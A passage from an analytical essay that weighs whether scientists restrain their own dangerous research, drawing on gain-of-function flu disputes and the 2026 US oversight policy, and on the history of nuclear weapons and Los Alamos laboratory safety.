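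The Cambridge group's best argument was about scale. Most laboratory accidents hurt the people in the room, who know the risks and chose the job, but a new flu virus that escaped could reach people everywhere who had no say in the work. Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the group who was then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory carried between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Even with the lowest death toll, a chance of one in 1,000 means 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year, which very few experiments could justify.

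Scientists for Science had two good replies. It argued that nobody can predict the benefits of basic research, so a risk-benefit calculation will tend to leave many of them out. It also argued that well-run laboratories with trained staff are a better defence than a list of forbidden experiments, because people have to study dangerous pathogens somehow. Fouchier disputed Lipsitch's numbers. He took into account the precautions in his own laboratory and estimated less than one accident of the relevant kind in 33 billion years.

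The two estimates differ by a factor of millions, although both men are scientists who know the subject well. Lipsitch started from how often people in high-containment laboratories get infected, which includes the effects of tiredness and broken equipment. Fouchier multiplied together the chances that each of several safeguards would fail, which gives a tiny number but is valid only if the failures are independent. They often aren't, because a badly managed laboratory will probably have poor training, maintenance and reporting all at once. Lipsitch's method therefore seems more trustworthy here, even if his range was too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's.

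The point about unpredictable benefits also applies to safer research, which weakens it as a defense of risky work. Money not spent on a risky flu experiment can fund a safer one, which may also produce unexpected findings. Scientists for Science had a stronger argument when they warned against restricting whole types of experiment. A rule aimed at a few projects can easily restrict many more, as happened in 2025.

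Whether someone did this kind of work was a better guide to which statement they signed than whether they were a scientist. The researchers who made the new viruses defended the work, while many of the critics were epidemiologists, biosafety specialists and microbiologists who worked on other things. The defenders knew more about what happens inside a containment laboratory, so their view shouldn't be dismissed as self-interest, but they were also the ones who would have had to give up some of their research.

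### How many give anything up?

Famous disputes involve a few dozen people, but a survey published in 2009 covered ordinary biologists. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences, and nearly 2,000 answered. About 15% said they had changed what they did because of worries about dual-use research, even though no rule required it. Some had decided against a project, and others had ended a collaboration or kept results to themselves.

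It is hard to say whether 15% is a lot. Most biologists do nothing that could plausibly help to make a weapon, so the share must be higher among those who had a reason to worry. If only a third of the respondents had seen any danger in their work, nearly half of that third had acted on it. But most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to. The figure also relies on respondents' reports of their own good behaviour. And a respondent could count as having changed their work without giving up much, for example by no longer working with one foreign colleague.

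The survey partly corrects the bias towards dramatic cases, because it also counts scientists who quietly dropped a project. Together, the survey and the flu moratorium suggest that the earlier illustrative figure of 80% is reasonable if "giving up" means accepting a delay. That figure looks much too high for abandoning a promising line of research, where 25% would be a more sensible guess.

### One willing laboratory is enough

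A disaster might still happen even if the figure were much better, because a dangerous experiment needs only one willing group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose an experiment is a bad idea, and 20 groups around the world are able to do it. Each group thinks hard about whether it should, and each has only a 5% chance of getting the answer wrong and going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

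1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

With five groups the risk would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%. For the risk with 20 groups to fall to 5%, each group could be wrong only about once in 390 decisions. Every group in this example estimates the benefits and risks honestly, and none is reckless or greedy. The group that acts is the one that has made the most optimistic mistake.

Real groups read the same journals and meet at the same conferences, so their decisions aren't independent. They tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the true chance that at least one goes ahead lower than 64%. If they all thought exactly alike, it would be 5%. But the H5N1 experiments show that the problem is real. Two groups on different continents did similar work at about the same time, so Kawaoka's paper would still have existed if Fouchier had decided against doing his experiments.

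The unilateralist's curse matters for any argument that relies on the character of leaders, because the outcome depends on the least careful scientist. Making the average scientist more careful therefore helps less than one would expect. A group that finds itself the only one willing to go ahead could take that as a sign that it is mistaken, and Bostrom and his colleagues recommend something like this. A decision that binds everyone, including those who disagree, is more dependable. The 2012 moratorium came fairly close because nearly all the leading flu researchers signed it, but it lasted only as long as they wanted it to.

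### Who decided afterwards

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that would make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more deadly or more transmissible, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop until a risk assessment was finished. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers, but that Lipsitch called it "really excellent news". In a statement that appears in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, NIH said it had funded these studies because they help to show which new germs might cause a pandemic, and admitted that the studies' risks "need to be understood better".

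The pause lasted until December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before paying for them. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered its principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger. Funding agencies such as NIH decided which proposals were risky enough to send to the department's panel, and by 2021 they had sent three. The panel met in private, and the public learned only from a 2019 news report in *Science* that the department had approved new H5N1 work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

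Three projects in about four years could mean that hardly anyone wanted to do such experiments, or that the agency deciding what to refer was reluctant to refer its own projects. A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 made the second explanation more plausible. Researchers there had made a hybrid of the Omicron variant and the original strain of the Covid virus to learn why Omicron causes milder disease. The hybrid killed more mice than Omicron but fewer than the original strain. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the work. NIH officials said the university should have told them about it first. The university replied that it had no duty to, because NIH grants had not paid for those experiments.

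In mice, the hybrid was more dangerous than Omicron but less dangerous than the original strain, so people disagreed about whether the team had made a virus more dangerous depending on which one they compared it with. The rules didn't make clear which comparison mattered, or whether a university could avoid federal review by paying for an experiment with non-federal money.

The NSABB was already working on broader rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a draft from that year would have extended reviews to pathogens with a low death rate, because Covid kills a small share of those it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Lipsitch told them that the draft made important advances but "leaves a lot of things unaddressed". The board had begun this round of discussions in January 2020, then paused them to focus on the pandemic, according to Zimmer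 and Mueller (2023).

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that sent more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn few details about risky projects.

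On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The order also told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

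Between 2012 and 2026, the power to make decisions about gain-of-function research moved from the researchers to their funders and then to the White House. Lipsitch and other scientists helped bring this about by pressing for outside control for more than a decade, against the wishes of colleagues who thought the existing safeguards were good enough.

### How the July 2026 policy works

The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its results. An experiment falls under the ban if it aims at any of seven outcomes, achieves one or has a substantial risk of achieving one, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to resist treatment or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and bringing back one that has died out. Research that might produce such an outcome counts as "potential" gain-of-function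 research, and the government can still fund it after a review. The text that ASPR published sets out these steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the investigator analyses the risks and benefits together with an institutional review entity. This is a group that the university or company sets up, with at least five members who know the science and have no conflict of interest. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful.
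3. The funding agency checks the attestations for the proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that the investigators have missed. If it wants to fund a project with potential risks, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. The independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government, examines the assessment and the plan and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. The agency then decides.
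5. Once the work is under way, the institutional review entity checks it at least once a year. If it turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which an investigator has answered no. Investigators and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be denied new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties apply to failing to notice and report dangerous results as well as to lying.

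The biggest change is the independent third-party review body. It includes specialists in law enforcement, national security and ethics as well as microbiologists, and the government has to publish their names, which it didn't do for the 2017 panel. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argues that funding agencies will no longer be able to judge their own projects. That is mostly true, because the body is independent of the programme that wants to fund a project. But it isn't independent of the government, since the agencies set it up and officials can sit on it, and it can only make recommendations.

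The investigator still makes the first classification. If a scientist attests that a project carries no such risk, the project normally never reaches the review body, unless someone at the institution or the funding agency disagrees or the body happens to audit it. The body can audit at most 25% of these attestations and could audit far fewer. If ten attestations in a year were wrong, the body would on average audit two or three of them even at the maximum rate.

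The process probably has to start with the scientists doing the experiment, because nobody outside the laboratory knows it as well. But Berg and Janet Mertz knew their experiment better than anyone, and it took Robert Pollack to see what was wrong with it. Scientists who overlook a hazard will attest in good faith that there isn't one. The threat of losing five years of funding will make them look harder, but it can't give them an outsider's view. Institutions could provide some of that view by having someone from another field read the negative attestations too, which the policy allows but doesn't require.

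In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) seems to accept that rules won't be enough. He asks all scientists to keep weighing what each experiment might achieve against the harm it might do, even when the rules don't class it as high-risk.

### The case against the new rules

Many scientists dislike the policy, including some who had asked for stricter control. ASM (2026), the main American society for microbiologists, supports "a robust oversight process" but objects that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather have the government spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).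 *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, who believes the aim is to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. It also quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, who is less hostile but thinks that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

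In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, Gronvall also objects that researchers often do experiments because they can't predict the results. This is a serious problem for a policy that defines research by its outcomes and punishes people for failing to recognize them. The policy reduces the problem a little by counting an outcome as a potential one only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. Scientists will still disagree about what is trivial, as Lipsitch and Fouchier did by a factor of millions.

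The penalties also favor caution. A scientist who wrongly answers no could lose five years of funding, while one who wrongly answers "possibly" loses some months to a review, and one who picks a different topic has no visible loss. So some people will avoid harmless work on dangerous germs. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the investigator, the institution's review entity, the third-party body and the funding agency can each stop a project with potential risks. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly turning down a good project, about 19% of good projects will not go ahead.

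Others doubt that the new body is needed. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap it fills and who chooses its members. Her first question has a fairly good answer. Under the 2017 framework, the agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided whether it needed a review, and hardly any of it was reviewed. Her second question is harder, because a government-appointed panel can become too strict or too lenient when the government changes.

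### The suspended tuberculosis projects

The critics' best evidence is that NIH suspended more than 40 projects in the summer of 2025, after the executive order that May. At least 22 of them were about tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an organization that campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. Tuberculosis was killing more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so few experts expect it to cause a sudden pandemic.

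Most of the suspended projects studied how the bacterium resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system, so that researchers could find new drugs and vaccines. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium. NIH had also stopped several projects that studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. ASM (2025) wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organizations, saying that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

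NIH specialists had tried to keep the list short. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe. But OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH says that the order called for every project that could potentially fall under the definition, that staff "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did, and that Memoli had them submit the full list for a temporary pause.

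These accounts are compatible. The staff judged the danger of each project, and Memoli held that the order had given that judgement to somebody else. He was a scientist himself and had spent years researching influenza at the same institute as the staff he corrected. His position is defensible as procedure, because the people who fund a field shouldn't alone decide whether it is safe. But the temporary pause for a full list would have been harmless only if someone had then reviewed the list quickly, which nobody did.

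NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agencies issue their guidance and the third-party body is set up, which were due in October and November 2026. In September, more than a year after the first suspensions, 40 projects were still waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis. Fouchier and Kawaoka's moratorium lasted a year and covered a handful of experiments on a virus that its maker called one of the most dangerous possible. The government's pause has lasted longer and has mostly stopped work that few specialists think could start a pandemic. Although scientists had been too slow to give up their own risky projects, the officials who took over the decision have held up safe ones for too long.

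## Does caution hold against rivals and funders? Nuclear weapons and the national laboratories

The record of the physicists who built nuclear weapons is a harder test of the third premise, that scientists stay cautious when rivals press ahead and funders want results. These physicists were competing with an enemy and were funded by a government at war, while the flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 were competing with one another for publications and nobody was pressing them to hurry.

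### Szilard's secrecy plan

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear bombs in the early 1930s. He had realized that if an atom struck by one particle gave off two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

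In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. He was unemployed in New York and paid for his experiments at Columbia University with borrowed money, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific documents. When he asked Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, to keep work on fission secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

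Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and said he would cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On March 15, as they finished writing it up, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority, and the group asked its journal to hold the papers back. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would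 delay printing them. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington supported the plan. Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

He had several reasons. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the enormous uranium bombs physicists then imagined. His team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly suggested that the Washington group had made the discovery first.

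In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits the paper with prompting official research in Britain and Germany. Although the laboratory had respectable reasons, its refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The physicists were better at keeping their results secret in 1940, once the war had begun. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to do the same. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned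 to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee of physicists controlled all American publication on the subject. Government officials had told the scientists to organize any censorship themselves.

This was self-governance at its most effective, and it supports Amodei's "long tradition" better than most cases do. But the physicists continued the research while withholding their results from Germany, and Szilard was helping to get government support for more of it. Secrecy protected their lead over a rival, and that kind of caution is much easier to keep up than caution that risks losing the lead.

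### Who decided that the air would not burn?

Teller's calculations later suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, was horrified. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

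Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and others then worked out whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The fire would spread only if fusing nitrogen atoms released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. In a version written up in 1946, the physicists made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure, for example about how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, and the margin was uncomfortably small only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. The physicists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and recommended more work. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, confirmed with better calculations that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

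The bomb's builders took the danger seriously and got the answer right, but they also decided for themselves that the answer was good enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, says there is no evidence that they ever took the question to civilian officials. Few people outside the project could have checked the physics, and wartime secrecy kept those few from doing so. But physicists could only estimate the remaining risk, and someone still had to decide whether to accept it on behalf of everyone on Earth.

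Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, raised this point in 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb underwater. He wrote that to an outsider the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Officials forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but it isn't clear that anything changed as a result.

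### Leaving, and objecting

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there and left. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds before the first test. He later recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

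Rotblat's case complicates the claim that competition causes recklessness. The race with Germany had persuaded many scientists to start work on the bomb, but nearly all of them continued when they no longer had a rival.

Other scientists tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that using it without notice would set off an arms race. The physicists Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who advised the secretary of war, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Scientists had given careful advice on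 both sides, so officials could choose the advice that suited their plans.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Oppenheimer chaired the committee. Most of the eight members present were scientists, and nearly all had helped build the first atomic bombs or direct wartime research.

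The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It predicted that the bomb would be hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones, with its power limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. None of the eight members present endorsed the effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because using it would slaughter vast numbers of civilians. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

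They also answered the argument about rivals. The six wrote that the Soviet Union might succeed whatever America did, but that an American Super would not deter it from trying. They argued that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. Fermi and Rabi thought existing methods would probably detect another country's test, so a pledge could work even without inspections.

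In the same report, these men supported other weapons work, asking the AEC to study ways of making more bomb material and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. In 1954, during the government's review of his security clearance, Oppenheimer was asked whether the majority's statement opposed only a crash programme, as people have sometimes described the advice. "No. It opposed the program," he said, according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

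Other scientists campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. Teller had wanted to build one for years. Lawrence, who had founded the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, went to Washington in October 1949 with his colleague Luis Alvarez to lobby officials and members of Congress. He also offered to help build the reactors the project would need. Both Teller and Lawrence stood to gain, and in 1952 they got a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. But they also had good reason to fear Stalin. In under two years, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and Communist armies were winning in China. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it".

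The AEC's commissioners disagreed among themselves and told the president that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The advisory committee reconsidered the matter in December, and no member wanted to change position. On January 31, 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In one well-known account, he asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb and, when told they could, said America had no choice.

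The committee was wrong to hope that the Soviet Union might need more than a decade. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used fusion in 1953. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, argued that the United States could still have waited safely, since it would have had time to catch up. York's argument is plausible, because atomic bombs could already destroy cities, but few presidents would have taken the risk.

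The scientists on the committee had held to their advice for three months against both a rival and their funder, and some suffered for it. Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges that led to the loss of his clearance. But once Truman had decided, Fermi worked on the weapon he had called evil, and so did Bethe, who had also opposed it. They had no power over the decision, but like most of Rotblat's colleagues, they didn't refuse to do the work.

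The illustrative 80% for the third premise therefore looks far too high. Scientists quite often keep giving cautious advice under pressure. But when their government wants a project and a rival may be close, the chance that scientists' refusals to work on it will stop it is probably under 10%.

### Two deaths and a leak

The physicists' daily work shows how careful they were when the decision was theirs alone. If too much plutonium comes together, or if nearby material reflects its neutrons back into it, it can "go critical", starting a chain reaction that releases an intense burst of radiation. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to that point. He dropped a brick onto the pile, the core went critical, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

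Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, with seven other people in the room. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the core and using a screwdriver blade to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room far from the core.

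Daghlian and Slotin both knew the danger. Slotin had done the experiment many times, and colleagues had warned him about it. The race for the bomb doesn't easily explain either accident, since Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's, which was the first. In this case the scientists doing the experiments needed a rule, and they got one only after the second death.

A slower and far less deadly failure occurred at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Associated Universities, a non-profit company set up by nine leading universities, had run the laboratory since 1947. In January 1997 staff found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near a research reactor. A pool for spent fuel had probably been leaking for about 12 years. The laboratory had agreed to install monitoring wells that would have revealed the leak, then repeatedly put off the work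 in favour of other spending. Officials didn't think the tritium threatened anyone's drinking water, but many residents no longer trusted the laboratory. In May the energy secretary, Federico Peña, dismissed Associated Universities.

Peña's decision was harsh if judged only by the harm to health, which was slight. It makes more sense as a response to the delay. The scientists who ran Brookhaven delayed even though they had no foreign rival or deadline. Their budget was limited, and they were more interested in physics than in a few wells.

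### Los Alamos under two kinds of manager

The University of California ran Los Alamos from its founding in 1943 until 2006, and companies with industrial members or partners have run it since. The place and the work stayed broadly the same when the manager changed, so this is about the closest thing in the record to an experiment on whether academic managers are more careful.

The university's last years running Los Alamos went badly. In July 2004 the director, Peter Nanos, a physicist and retired admiral, suspended nearly all work after a laser partly blinded a student and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, which investigates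 federal programmes for Congress. Review teams found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which needed fixing before work could resume. The report also described a long-standing attitude among employees that precautions were "too cumbersome and really not necessary".

The Energy Department had decided in 2003 to let others compete for the contract, and a consortium took over in June 2006. It included the engineering firm Bechtel, the nuclear company BWX Technologies and, GAO notes, the University of California itself.

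The new managers soon had serious safety problems at the Plutonium Facility, where workers make and test the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In August 2011 technicians put plutonium rods dangerously close together, and the laboratory narrowly avoided a criticality accident, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The trade report *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4* reports 16 violations of criticality rules in 2011, 15 in 2012 and nearly as many in the first half of 2013.

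In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, a nuclear physicist and weapons designer, paused the facility's work. Official accounts, such as the Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016), describe this as his decision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) adds that Neile Miller had telephoned him after four federal safety experts warned her. Miller was then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. She recalled that McMillan was "reluctant" and thought he could fix the problems while work continued, but that he agreed during the call. At the time the laboratory had one junior engineer fully qualified to prevent criticality accidents.

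| | 2004 stand-down | 2013 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | University of California | Consortium including Bechtel and the university |
| Head of the laboratory | Physicist | Physicist |
| What stopped | Nearly all of the laboratory | Most work with plutonium |
| How long | Weeks for low-risk work, up to seven months for most high-risk work | About four years for the main weapons work |
| Estimated cost | $121 million to $370 million in total | More than $1 million a day in lost productivity |

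One part of the government had asked for the shutdown, but the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a physicist, visited during the pause in 2014 to stress that restarting the work was "a very high priority". The laboratory had missed 29 planned tests of weapon cores by 2017, yet the Energy Department paid it more than $10 million in bonus profits in one year for its work on warhead reliability. Los Alamos officials answered their critics in an internal memo assuring employees that the facility was safe, according to *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (Bryan, 2017).

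A different part of Los Alamos caused a worse accident during the pause. Workers there had packed nitrate waste with an organic, wheat-based cat litter instead of the usual mineral kind, and the mixture could heat itself. In February 2014 a drum of it burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico. The accident exposed about 20 workers to small doses of radiation and closed the repository for nearly three years. The laboratory took this risk unintentionally, because people who should have known the chemistry failed to catch a change in a written procedure.

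### The latest findings

A new company, Triad, has run Los Alamos since 2018. Its members are the research organization Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California, with industrial firms as partners. Triad's most persistent critic has been the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency that reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites.

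In October 2025 the Safety Board told the energy secretary that the Plutonium Facility's new safety analysis relied on assumptions that nobody could technically verify. Much of the dispute concerns an earthquake followed by a fire. After a 2009 recommendation from the Safety Board, the Energy Department committed to a ventilation system that would keep filtering the air even after a severe earthquake. It dropped that plan in 2022 and now relies on the building and its sprinklers to keep most of the plutonium inside.

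According to DNFSB (2025), the laboratory calculates that without these protections a person outside the site could receive a radiation dose of 257 rem, which could be fatal. With them, the dose would be about 7 rem, below the department's guideline of 25. That leaves some room for error, but a true dose more than about 3.6 times the estimate would exceed the guideline. The Safety Board's staff thought the overall strategy included adequate controls, but objected that this approach needs many assumptions about doors, fires and weather, while a filter needs few. NNSA's local office approved a revision of the facility's safety rules, with conditions, in February 2026, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026).

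Smaller incidents continue. In April 2026, a torn waste bag spread contamination along a corridor (DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report*, 2026). In May, workers broke a safety requirement by blocking a ventilation duct without the control room's knowledge. In June, a furnace caught fire inside a sealed work cabinet while nobody was in the room. It held no nuclear material, but the inspectors pointed out that most such cabinets have no automatic fire suppression (Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*, 2026). But in February, a crew that unexpectedly found plutonium fragments followed procedure by stopping and calling for help (DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026*, 2026).

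### Why the comparison is weak

The 2013 pause, which came after industry arrived, was far longer than the one in 2004, but that doesn't establish that safety got worse. A long pause can mean that the danger was worse, that the managers were more careful about restarting, or that they were bad at fixing things. The pauses also differed in kind, since the one in 2004 stopped the whole laboratory, including its office work, while the one in 2013 affected the most hazardous building on the site.

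Other things changed along with the manager. The Plutonium Facility, which opened in 1978, was ageing, and Congress now wants it to make far more plutonium cores than Los Alamos made under the university. Most of the staff stayed under the new manager and presumably kept their habits, including the attitude to precautions that GAO criticized. In its July 2013 letter about criticality safety, DNFSB (2013) called some of the problems long-standing and blamed flaws in federal oversight as well as in the laboratory's own checks.

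Management of Livermore also passed from the University of California to a consortium that included the university and Bechtel, in 2007. Yet in 2017 Los Alamos was the only US weapons site that the government judged deficient in controlling the risk of a chain reaction. If industrial management were the main cause, Livermore should have had the same problem. The history of one plutonium building probably explains the deficiency better than the type of manager does.

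A more basic problem for Amodei's claim is that every director of Los Alamos, before and after 2006, has been a scientist. The change of contractor therefore can't show whether scientists lead laboratories more safely than other people do, because it tested only whether universities manage them more safely than consortia.

### Taking safety away from the builders

Congress had long since concluded that the people who build nuclear technology shouldn't also have the final say on its safety. From 1946 the AEC made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, chaired it from 1961 to 1971. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of being too lenient with an industry it wanted to succeed. Its leaders had played down doubts about emergency cooling systems for reactors, but some of its own experts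 expressed those doubts at public hearings.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian reactors and could license them, inspect them, fine their owners and shut them down. Research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The weapons sites had no outside regulator and still judged their own safety.

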